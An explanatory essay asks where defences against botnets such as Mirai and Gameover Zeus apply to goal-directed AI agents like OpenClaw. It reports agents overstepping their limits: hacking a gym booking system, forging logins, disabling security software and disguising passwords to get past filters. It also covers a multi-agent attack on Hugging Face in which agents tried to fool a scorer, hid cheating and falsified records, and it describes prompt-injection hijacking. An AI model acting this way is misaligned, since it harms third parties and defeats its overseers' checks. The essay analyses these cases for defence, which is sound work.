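# Where goal-directed AI agents break the analogy with botnet nodes

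## What is a botnet node, and why compare AI agents with one?

A botnet is a set of internet-connected devices that run malicious software and carry out the commands of one remote operator. Each device is a botnet node, or bot. The operator controls the devices as a group "without the knowledge or permission of the computers' owners" (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*). Criminals use botnets for purposes such as knocking websites offline and faking clicks on advertisements. Defenders have spent about two decades learning how to break them up.

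An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it use tools repeatedly to pursue a task. Early in 2026, tens of thousands of people began running such agents on home machines and rented servers, often with little supervision. Security researchers and the head of at least one AI company have since used botnet terms to describe what might follow. Those terms suggest using the same defences against agents as against botnets, but these defences worked because of particular facts about bots that may or may not be true of agents.

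### How a bot works: the case of Mirai

Mirai appeared in August 2016. It infected home routers, internet-connected cameras and digital video recorders, and it became the template for many later botnets. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues reconstructed how it worked from its source code and seven months of measurements.

An infected device sent connection requests to random internet addresses, looking for machines that answered on Telnet, an old protocol for logging in remotely. When one answered, the bot tried ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a list of 62 common factory defaults. If a pair worked, the bot sent it to a report server along with the victim's address. A separate loader program then logged in, identified the type of system and installed the matching version of the malware. The new bot deleted the downloaded file, disguised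 the name of its running process and shut down rival malware. It then looked for further victims and listened for orders from a command server.

An order specified a target, a type of attack and a duration. Every bot that received it sent traffic to the target at the same moment, and the flood made the target unreachable. According to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, one such attack, on the blog of security journalist Brian Krebs, peaked at 623 gigabits per second. Another, in October 2016, hit Dyn, a company that translates website names into addresses, and for a time many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix or Twitter.

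A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help, and Mirai was both a worm and a botnet. According to Bursztein, it doubled in size every 76 minutes in its first hours. It controlled about 65,000 devices within a day and about 600,000 at its peak.

The operators made the money, while the owners of the infected cameras and routers paid for the electricity and the connection. Two of Mirai's creators, Paras Jha and Josiah White, had a company that sold protection against traffic floods to people who hosted Minecraft game servers. *Mirai and Its Heirs*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, recounts how Jha and White's company launched the attacks it then offered to stop, and rented out attack time to others. Jha published the source code in the autumn of 2016, and imitators built their own botnets. One of them, Daniel Kaye, confessed to taking $10,000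 from a Liberian internet provider to attack its competitors. Jha and a third partner, Dalton Norman, later infected more than 100,000 additional devices, which they used mainly for advertising fraud.

A Mirai bot regularly looked up a domain name to learn its command server's current address, and Bursztein and colleagues counted those look-ups to estimate the size of each rival Mirai botnet. Defenders who gain control of the domain name can point it at their own machine, called a sinkhole. The bots then report to the sinkhole, so defenders can count them and the operator can no longer reach them. Some operators responded with peer-to-peer botnets, whose bots pass orders to one another so that there is no single command server to seize. Hajime, which infected the same sort of device as Mirai in the same period, was a peer-to-peer botnet.

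### What an AI agent consists of

OpenClaw is the agent most often compared with botnets. It is an open-source personal assistant by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, who first called it Clawdbot and then, briefly, Moltbot. Here and below, an agent's "owner" is the person who installed it or whose machine or account it runs on. OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, runs on the owner's machine and connects to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), when the owner sends a message, the gateway gathers the chat history, the agent's skills (add-ons for particular jobs), and the tools the agent may use, then sends all this to a language model.

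The model returns text. If the text includes a request to use a tool, such as running a command or sending an email, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the loop reaches a limit. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so an agent's memory is whatever the software saves and feeds back in. Claw Times describes one OpenClaw installation whose memory was a folder of unencrypted text files.

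The model usually runs on a different computer from the agent. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and the agent reaches it over the internet through the owner's account. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission, on any hardware powerful enough. Because most of the computing for a hosted model happens on the provider's computers, an OpenClaw owner doesn't need a powerful machine. *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz's analysis for the security firm Bitsight, lists an old laptop, a Raspberry Pi (a cheap computer the size of a playing card) and a rented server as common choices. Setup then requires only installing the program and connecting it to a model provider.

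A bot serves its operator, but agents differ in whose purpose they serve. An owner-tasked agent works on what its owner asked, whatever means it chooses. A hijacked agent serves an outsider who has redirected it, for example through prompt injection, which is text placed where the agent will read it and written to make it follow the outsider's instructions. Cruz gives the example of an email containing a command invisible to the human eye, sent to someone whose agent handles the inbox. A self-directed agent pursues an end that no person gave it. Any of these agents might also seek things like money or continued operation because they help with some other end. These are usually called instrumental goals.

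### Why the comparison is tempting

Like Mirai, an OpenClaw agent runs in the background all day on a machine its owner may seldom look at. Censys observes that owners of infected routers often have no way of noticing the infection unless their connection suffers. Owners of agents know that they installed something, but many know little more. Cruz describes people clicking through the setup screens, including explicit warnings, to get the fashionable tool running. Steinberger himself advised most non-technical people not to install OpenClaw.

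The installations also share their flaws. Mirai needed only 62 passwords because manufacturers had shipped huge numbers of devices with the same few logins. Every copy of a given OpenClaw version contains the same mistakes, and *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026. In February the security-rating firm SecurityScorecard identified 12,812 installations on which an outsider could run commands, according to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*. Most of the installations the firm found were running versions older than the 29 January release, which fixed three serious flaws.

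OpenClaw's control panel is meant for use from the machine it runs on, but *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed classification scheme for agents, notes that faulty configuration, cloud hosting and owners' choices frequently expose it to the public internet. Cruz found that owners who try to reach the assistant from anywhere get an error message, which they bypass either by turning off a security check or by placing a relay in front of the program that makes every visitor look local. The software required a password for remote visitors but accepted the single letter "a" as one.

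Accounts differ on how much owners are to blame for this. Constantinescu (2026), citing SecurityScorecard, reports in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* that the program accepted outside connections by default. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that it listens only locally by default, and in Cruz's walk-through the owner chooses the setting during setup.

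In SecurityScorecard's post *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, Jeremy Turner, the company's head of threat intelligence, predicted that "somebody will try to make a botnet out of these exposures". Turner had an ordinary botnet in mind. An attacker gets in through the exposed agent and gains the machine's computing power and connection, plus whatever accounts the agent could use. The attack doesn't depend on the agent having aims.

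### How many agents are exposed

In one of the first counts, on 31 January 2026, Censys searched its scans of the internet for web pages with the control panel's title and found 21,639, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most still required an access token. The most recent figure is from October, when *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Censys had found more than 54,000. Much larger numbers circulated in between, and *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) tried to reconcile some of them.

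| Date (2026) | Count | Source | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Title of the control panel's web page |
| 27 January–8 February | over 30,000 | Cruz | Daily scans of the default port, added up over the period |
| February | 24,034, then 40,214 | SecurityScorecard, in Techzine | Page title, then the site's icon |
| 12 February | over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, in Constantinescu | Application fingerprint, according to CyberDesserts |
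| Late March | about 500,000 | *ASTELD* | "Live checks" reported elsewhere |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts, from Censys data | Application fingerprint, scanned within about a day |
| Published 13 October | over 54,000 | Sabin, from Censys data | Exposed control panels |

The counts differ partly because scanners recognise the program in different ways. SecurityScorecard's count was two thirds higher when it searched by icon than when it had searched by title, although new installations were also appearing in the meantime. A fingerprint combines several technical traits of a server's response, so it also detects copies whose responses don't include the program's name. Scans that rely on the name alone find far fewer copies, and CyberDesserts says the two approaches could differ by a factor of 1,000.

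The count also depends on the unit and the period. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that the 40,214 installations SecurityScorecard counted sat on only 28,663 internet addresses, and Cruz's total includes machines that were online for a single day. Measurements of Mirai had the same problem. Antonakakis and colleagues saw its probes coming from 55.4 million addresses over seven months, though the botnet never held more than about 600,000 devices at once. The address count was so much higher because internet providers keep reassigning addresses.

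Some of the drop from 135,000 to 63,070 was probably real. CyberDesserts attributes it to owners closing off their panels after the bad publicity, which is plausible, but the two counts come from different companies' scanners, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The half-million figure is hard to believe. It dates from within days of the 63,070 count and is about eight times as large, and *ASTELD* repeats it from other reports, whereas CyberDesserts published the exact query it used. The three counts based on Censys data come closest to a consistent series, and they suggest that tens of thousands of OpenClaw panels have been exposed since the end of January, fewer than the number of bots Mirai had after one day.

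These figures are not counts of agents, because scans miss any agent that only its own machine can reach. If an owner closes the port, the agent drops out of the total but keeps all its access. An exposed panel also does not mean that an agent has been hijacked, and Sabin notes that the findings do not establish whether the systems are exploitable. The exposed installations also run in different places from Mirai's bots. About half of those in the March count were on the servers of three Chinese cloud companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

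### Amodei's warning and the replies

The comparison reached a much wider public in September 2026 through *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The essay argued for slowing AI development. One of its two main reasons was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents under test attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a more capable but no better behaved swarm could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", and put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

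*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collected reactions from security professionals. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people can assert any science-fiction plot if they don't have to show how it could become real. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at iVerify, thought taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible, and expensive, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Dhamani thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice.

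Notch has a point, because the essay moves from the incident to the botnet in one sentence and does not explain how the swarm would spread or keep itself running. That gap is a reason to withhold belief in the claim but not to reject it, since Notch did not identify a step that would fail. Dhamani's objection is more specific, but it applies mostly to the word "entire". Mirai never came close to controlling the whole internet, yet a few hundred thousand weak devices aimed at one company still cut people off from some of the world's largest websites.

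Two other people Sabin interviewed set a similar threshold. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Jack Nelson of Ivanti said that a swarm could be dangerous without being perfect. So the professionals disagree more about the scale and timing of serious harm from swarms of agents than about whether it could happen, and neither side offered much evidence on scale or timing.

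### Five facts that botnet defences relied on

The argument is easier to settle one defence at a time. Every defence against botnets depends on some fact about bots, called here its enabling condition. A sinkhole, for example, works because bots go to a known place for their orders. Sinkholes became much less effective when operators built botnets without such a place, even though the bots were as simple as ever. For each defence, we can identify the enabling condition and check whether agents meet it. Five conditions come up repeatedly.

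1. A bot has no ends of its own. Every Mirai attack served the person who ran the botnet or someone who had paid for it, and Bursztein could often infer the motive from the list of targets. Remove the operator's profit or liberty and the attacks stop, unless somebody else takes over the bots.
2. A bot waits for orders. Cut off from its command server, a Mirai bot could go on looking for victims, but it had nobody to attack.
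3. A bot runs fixed code, so defenders who have studied one copy can recognise the others. Connection requests carry a number that is normally random, and Mirai's code always set it equal to the address it was probing. Antonakakis and colleagues would have expected about 86 such requests in their data by chance. They recorded 116.2 billion.
4. A bot never talks to its owner. The owner of an infected camera got nothing from the malware and had no reason to keep it. Mirai did not even survive a restart, so switching the camera off and on again removed it, at least until the next infection.
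5. A bot costs almost nothing to run. This condition helped the operators, who had no large bill that anyone could refuse to let them pay. If agents fail to meet it, defenders gain, and Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that the need for models and computing power is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

The answers depend on whose purpose the agent serves. A hijacked agent can come close to being a bot, since it works for an outsider and may get its next instructions by returning to a web page that the outsider edits. An owner-tasked agent differs on the fourth condition, because its purpose is to talk to its owner.

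## In what sense does an AI agent have objectives of its own?

Police can stop a botnet's attacks by arresting its operator because the bots have no purpose apart from the operator's. Whether this would work against AI agents depends on whether they have objectives of their own, a phrase people use in at least four senses.

1. An assigned task. An owner asks for a table at a restaurant and the agent tries to book one. The objective belongs to the agent only in the way an errand belongs to whoever runs it.
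2. A chosen means. The owner didn't say how to get the table. If the agent pretends to be a regular customer, that was the agent's choice.
3. A trained disposition. Developers reward a model for some kind of behaviour, such as carrying on after an error, and the model then tends to behave that way in situations the developers never considered.
4. An unassigned end. The agent pursues something that no person gave it, across different tasks, and continues when its owner wants it to stop.

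An agent is self-directed only if it has a goal that no one assigned it. There is plenty of evidence that current agents choose how to pursue their goals and have dispositions from training, but much weaker evidence that they have unassigned goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI, which would usually involve such goals, as limited and often anecdotal.

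### Testing for goal-directedness

One way to tell whether a system pursues a goal is to block its usual route to a result and see whether it finds another.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone disconnects the heater, the thermostat keeps switching a dead circuit while the room gets colder. A Mirai bot does slightly better, since it tries another password when one fails and another address when the passwords run out. But Mirai's programmers wrote those routines in advance. If a camera's owner turns off Telnet, the bot can't look for a different way into that camera until somebody writes new code. An agent can often find a route that nobody wrote down. When a website blocks a download, it can search for a copy elsewhere, write a program to fetch the file or ask someone for access. It may also give up, so passing the test is a matter of degree.

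*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how goal-directed a system is. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better we can predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it is optimising a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

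In their example, a mouse has cheese on either its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal of getting cheese gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For a prediction of 50% each way, it is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

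Two properties of the measure fit the blocking test. A system scores zero for any goal its decisions cannot affect, so the thermostat's score for room temperature drops to zero once someone disconnects the heater. The maximum score also grows with the number of options. A thermostat that chooses between on and off scores at most 0.69 per decision, while a system that reliably picks the one useful action out of a thousand scores about 6.9.

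A low score can mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by comparing each model with its own abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (best performance the model's abilities allow − random performance)

In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained some error. The researchers had already tested how accurately the model measured blocks when that was its only job, so they could calculate how tall a tower it should have been able to build. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, even if the tower wasn't the best one possible.

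The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat. In another task, closer to the blocking test, a 15-block tower collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. These results are old for this field, and the agents of 2026 gave up much less readily.

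Neither measure shows where a goal came from. An agent that guards a website would get the same score whether the site's owner or a thief gave the order. Good behaviour isn't enough to identify the source either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that a system with misaligned objectives may behave helpfully when that serves those objectives.

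### One server, three kinds of agent

Suppose someone runs an agent on a home server and tells it to keep a website online. The disk fills up and the site goes down, so the agent deletes some old files and restarts the site. When the disk fills again, the agent uses the owner's saved card to rent space on another company's server and moves the site there. It might also install a second copy of itself on the rented server, so that one copy can keep the site running if the other crashes. The owner may be furious about the bill, but the agent is still owner-tasked, because everything it did served the task the owner gave it.

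Suppose a stranger posts instructions for the agent in a comment on the site, and the agent starts sending visitors to a page that steals passwords. This hijacked agent is pursuing a goal that the stranger supplied, although it may be as inventive as before about how to achieve it.

Withdrawing the task reveals more about where a goal came from than blocking a route to it does. If the owner closed the site and told the agent that the job was over, but the second copy kept renting servers for a purpose nobody had given it, the agent would be self-directed. If the agent instead cancelled the rented server and stopped, the server and the second copy would have been only means of doing the job.

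This test can also give a false positive. The second copy may never have received the message, or its software may keep reloading the old instruction from a saved file. From outside, a forgotten agent that still follows last year's instruction looks much like an agent with an objective of its own, and is probably far more common.

### Ordinary requests that led to attacks

Andrew, an Australian who worked for an AI company, asked an OpenClaw agent running Anthropic's Claude model to book a place in a popular morning gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and used it to reserve classes months earlier than the system normally allowed (Sharma, 2026, *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, drawing on a report by Australia's ABC). According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, Andrew then asked it to move him up a waitlist. The agent found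 that the software let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list.

Andrew set the task but never asked the agent to remove anyone. The agent chose that method itself. But a person can move up a waitlist only if somebody ahead leaves it, so the agent had few honest options beyond waiting or reporting that it couldn't do the task, and it did neither.

This is one anecdote, and controlled experiments give a better idea of what causes such behaviour. For *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, the AI security company Irregular built a simulated network for a fictional firm, with servers, applications and internal services, and gave agents three routine jobs there.

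In the first experiment, a lead agent told a second agent to retrieve a document from the firm's internal wiki. The second agent got an "access denied" message and reported it. The lead agent rejected this explanation and kept demanding the document. Under this pressure, the second agent studied the wiki's source code, found a secret key, forged an administrator's login and fetched the document.

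In the second case, an agent managing a backup server was asked to download a file. The file was malware, and the server's security software blocked it. The agent tried to turn the security software off but lacked the necessary rights. It then found an administrator's password in a local file, used it to disable the protection and completed the download.

In the third experiment, one agent wrote social media posts and another reviewed them. A malicious user asked for a post that included login details. The reviewer objected, but gave in when the writer replied that management had approved the content and that failure would cost the company money. When a filter blocked the post, the agents disguised the password to get it past the filter.

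Irregular says that it used no adversarial prompting. That fits the wiki and backup server experiments, but the third began with a malicious request, so it is closer to a hijacking. The agents' standing instructions also matter. They didn't mention hacking or security, but they included the kind of line developers commonly use, such as "in case of an error, analyze it and find a way to proceed". An agent that treats denied access as an error is following that instruction, though not in a way its author had in mind.

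In its summary of the work, Irregular describes the models only as standard frontier models and says they attacked "in a meaningful fraction of runs". The experiments therefore show that routine work can lead to attacks, but not how often. Irregular also cites a real case from February 2026, in which a login requirement blocked a coding agent that was trying to stop a web server. The agent found another way to get full control of the machine and used it without asking.

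### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The same pattern appeared on a much larger scale in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

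The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise gave an agent a program with a known flaw and told it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, using only that flaw. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which they had not planned. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

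About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on what OpenAI called a "highly-persistent internal model", a research model it did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

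Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise. They could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would inspect their records and fail anyone who had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

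METR had AI agents read the records of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment and tag each one's apparent reasons for joining. A participant could receive several tags.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
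| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was the scorer for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these motive tags carefully. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help, and hoped to find something interesting and share it.

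The agents divided up the work. One agent, which named itself PHASEONE after its exercise, sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Recipients passed parts of the work on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to PHASEONE. Other agents coordinated the attack itself and gave the attackers separate "lanes". Agents posted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other. This didn't always help, as when one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, got no reply and went ahead.

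Some agents gave up their own chance of passing. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to run experiments that could ruin those agents' own exercises. One volunteer received a message telling it to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agent still had a very large budget and hesitated, but after others urged it on, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

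The assigned task doesn't fully explain such behaviour, since these agents risked that task to help others. A trained disposition to cooperate might explain it. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The agents may also have been confused about who was in charge. METR thinks they may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

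Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Another agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset from a compromised system and asked the board for permission. A fellow agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the agent that had asked obeyed. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. METR found only between three and six that considered alerting a human, and none did.

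The behaviour METR describes can be explained without assuming that the agents had a goal nobody assigned them. Nearly all the large projects led back to the scorer, which mattered only because of the exercises. However, METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

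The counts of what the agents did are more reliable than the claims about their motives. METR believes it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board for the main week. But the roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It made errors that took them some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR warns that this may have made the agents look better coordinated, or better intentioned, than they were. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, though the cases METR found were small tests. METR stands by its conclusions. OpenAI paid no fee for the investigation, but it supplied the computing and could remove confidential details from the report.

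### Were the agents "rogue"?

Much of the coverage called the agents "rogue", and several critics objected. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do." He said that the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it, and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the incident an example of negligence.

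Breunig (2026), in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, supports the argument with a job advertisement for the team that trains OpenAI's agents. In it, OpenAI describes the aim as "persistent, proactive intelligence" that can operate computers and collaborate with people and other agents. Breunig points out that these qualities made the agents such capable hackers.

Misra's explanation is plausible, and it doesn't require the agents to have formed an agenda of their own. If training taught them to persist and cooperate, and the exercise gave them a task to persist at, then the training and the task account for most of what METR saw. The explanation also rightly places responsibility on the company that trained and tested the agents.

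The word "exactly" is too strong, though. METR did not investigate the training, so nobody outside OpenAI can confirm what behavior the training rewarded. OpenAI had also told the agents to use only the intended flaw, and there is no sign that anyone trained them to attack Hugging Face or wanted them to. The agents seem to have applied general habits to a target that no person had picked.

The explanation doesn't make the behaviour less dangerous either. If ordinary training for useful qualities produced it, that is more worrying than a malfunction peculiar to one model. Other companies also want persistent and cooperative agents, so we should expect more of the same behaviour.

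Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, argues that AI cannot think for itself or take independent actions, and that the word "rogue" helps companies escape blame. Higgins is right to worry about companies escaping blame, but a defender does not need to know whether AI can think. On Dennett's view, we can attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict it, and attributing to these agents the goal of finding the scorer helped predict a good deal about where they would go next. Higgins also doubts that agents in other recent OpenAI incidents were under any restriction against hacking outside servers. In the Hugging Face incident, though, at least one agent noted in its reasoning that it had authority to attack only the program in its exercise.

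The two sides mostly agree about what happened but disagree over whether behaviour that comes from training can count as the agent's own. For anyone borrowing methods from botnet defence, it matters more whether a person chose the target, and in July nobody did. As Axios observed, humans defined the objective and the agents improvised the means.

### Can we still arrest the operator?

Arresting an operator stops that person from giving further orders and warns others who might try the same thing. Even for botnets, this was an incomplete remedy, since imitators were already using Mirai's code by the time its creators pleaded guilty. Still, it made sense because a person with something to lose was behind every attack. With agents, it should work only where a person's intent drives the attack.

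Criminals who hijack agents, or deploy their own, are operators in the same sense as people who run botnets. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI researcher, expects such criminals to deliberately use groups of agents like those in the July incident, Axios reports. The threat of prison applies to them as it did to Mirai's creators, but an arrest may take longer to have an effect. Unlike a Mirai bot, an agent with a broad instruction can keep working on it while its operator is in custody, until someone finds the agent and stops it.

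When an agent is working on a task from its owner, the owner can be found but often had no harmful intent to deter. Andrew, for example, wanted a gym class. A law against hacking has little effect on people who don't expect their requests to lead to hacking. Making owners and developers pay for the damage could work better, since it gives them a reason to limit what their agents can do and to drop instructions to get past every obstacle.

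The owner of an agent that uses a hosted model is also normally easier for defenders to identify than Mirai's creators, who took care to hide, because the owner has an account with the provider. In the Hugging Face incident, the responsible company, OpenAI, was known and cooperated with investigators. According to METR, OpenAI deactivated the research model and restricted access to it, and Axios reports that the company slowed some of its research. Withdrawing a model removes a trained disposition from every agent that depends on that model, which no arrest could do, but the developer can withdraw it fully only while it controls all the copies.

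Nobody could be arrested for what a self-directed agent did, because no person would have wanted it done. Its developer might still be liable for carelessness, but any deterrence would have to target the agent itself. The July incident gives some idea of how agents respond to threats. Some volunteered and accepted "permadeath", so the prospect of ending their own run did not always deter them. Others weighed the risks, and one abandoned an experiment on the scorer because it might have kept the agent from passing.

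Most of the agents on the board also believed that the scorer would fail them for cheating, but they did not stop. They warned newcomers away from evidence that might disqualify them and looked for ways to make cheating appear legitimate. Many had impossible exercises and would certainly have failed if they had been honest. Agents with a fair chance of success might respond differently. But when an agent cannot succeed honestly, it may mainly learn from the threat of punishment to hide what it does.

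## Does seizing the command server still stop the population?

Defenders can also stop a botnet without arresting anyone, by cutting the connection between the operator and the bots. When all the bots take orders from one command server, this takes four steps.

1. An analyst takes apart a captured copy of the malware and finds the address or domain name where it looks for orders.
2. Police or a security company, often with a court order, take over the server or have the domain registry point the name at a sinkhole.
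3. The bots contact the same name as before and reach the sinkhole, which gives them nothing to do.
4. The operator can rent another server the same day but can't tell the bots where it is, because defenders now hold the only channel for telling them anything.

In *SoK*, a survey of botnets active up to 2012, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues called centralised botnets "easy targets" for this reason. Seizing the command server works because defenders can learn from the code where the bots will look for orders, and because a bot without orders starts no new attacks.

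Botnet operators tried early on to keep control of their bots even if they lost a domain name. Some malware used the date to generate new names. But defenders who worked out the formula could generate the same names and take control of them first.

### Botnets with no server to seize

Dependence on a central server doesn't reliably distinguish bots from agents, because botnets began to operate without one about twenty years ago. Storm, a peer-to-peer botnet that sent spam, appeared in January 2007. In most such botnets, each bot keeps a list of the addresses of some other bots, called a peer list. It contacts those bots at regular intervals to pick up any new orders and update its list.

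Rossow and colleagues identified two weaknesses in this design. The bots have to cooperate with one another, and they can't check who the others are, because that would require a central authority, which the design is meant to avoid. A defender can therefore run a machine that behaves like a bot and gives its neighbours false peer lists, which is called peer-list poisoning. To sinkhole a whole network, defenders add their own machines to as many lists as possible, push out the real entries, and stop the isolated bots from switching to a backup channel.

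Storm was an easy target. Its bots used the time to calculate where in the network to look for orders, and researchers who did the same calculation could put their own machines there. Its orders also had no digital signature to prove they came from the operator, so anyone could make the bots run a program. Later operators signed their orders, which stopped defenders from forging them but did not protect the bots' peer lists. Rossow and colleagues tested attacks on the peer lists of the four families still active in November 2012.

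| Botnet | How a bot treats its peer list | Backup channel | Prospects for a sinkhole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | Accepts a whole new list at once | Domain names that lead to other infected machines | Good; researchers had already sinkholed two versions |
| ZeroAccess | Keeps the most recent entries, so newer false ones push out the real ones | None | Good, with time |
| Sality | Keeps peers that have answered correctly in the past | None, though other malware it had installed might restore contact | Poor |
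| Zeus | Updates entries when peers contact it, but blocks addresses that do so too often | Fixed addresses, then 1,000 new domain names a week | Temporary, unless defenders also take the domain names |

On 30 May 2014 the US Justice Department and its partners moved against Gameover Zeus, the peer-to-peer version of Zeus. *GameOver* (2014), by CrowdStrike, one of the security companies involved, describes three measures that had to happen together. Investigators worked out the formula for the backup domain names and sinkholed them. They released a peer list that spread from bot to bot and kept the operators from adding new peers. They also took the operators' servers offline so that nobody could retake the botnet in the first few hours.

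CrowdStrike put the number of machines cut off at more than two million and called this a lower bound. That is over ten times the roughly 140,000 bots that Rossow and colleagues saw in one day in November 2012. CrowdStrike also warns that researchers' monitoring tools had filled the network with misleading traffic, which the company tried to filter out, so the count is uncertain.

The operation also disabled CryptoLocker, ransomware that Gameover Zeus often installed. CryptoLocker had to exchange keys with a server before it could encrypt a victim's files, so investigators stopped it by sinkholing its domain names. Within days, Virus Bulletin (2014) reported one security firm's estimate that new infections had fallen from 8,000 a day to almost zero, though it was too early to know whether the drop would last.

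Defenders could stop a population of bots that had no single command server. To do so, they had to find every backup channel in the code, and the bots had to do nothing new once all the channels had failed.

### Agents that choose the next step themselves

A Mirai bot's orders left it nothing to decide, but an operator can give an agent just a goal, such as obtaining a company's customer records, and leave the model to work out the steps. That agent still has work to do if it stops hearing from its operator because of an arrest or a seized server.

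Whether seizing the command server stops an agent depends on when the surrounding software calls the model. If the software calls it only when the operator sends a message, cutting off those messages stops the agent, just as it stopped a bot. If the software also calls the model after every step or on a timer, the agent can continue until it finishes, gives up or runs out of resources.

Backup channels are also harder to block. Investigators could list Gameover Zeus's backup domain names in advance because the formula for generating them was in the code. An agent that loses one channel can look for another that appears nowhere in its code, so defenders can't sinkhole the new channel in advance. The agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident similarly improvised a message board.

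### Malware that puts its next action to a vote

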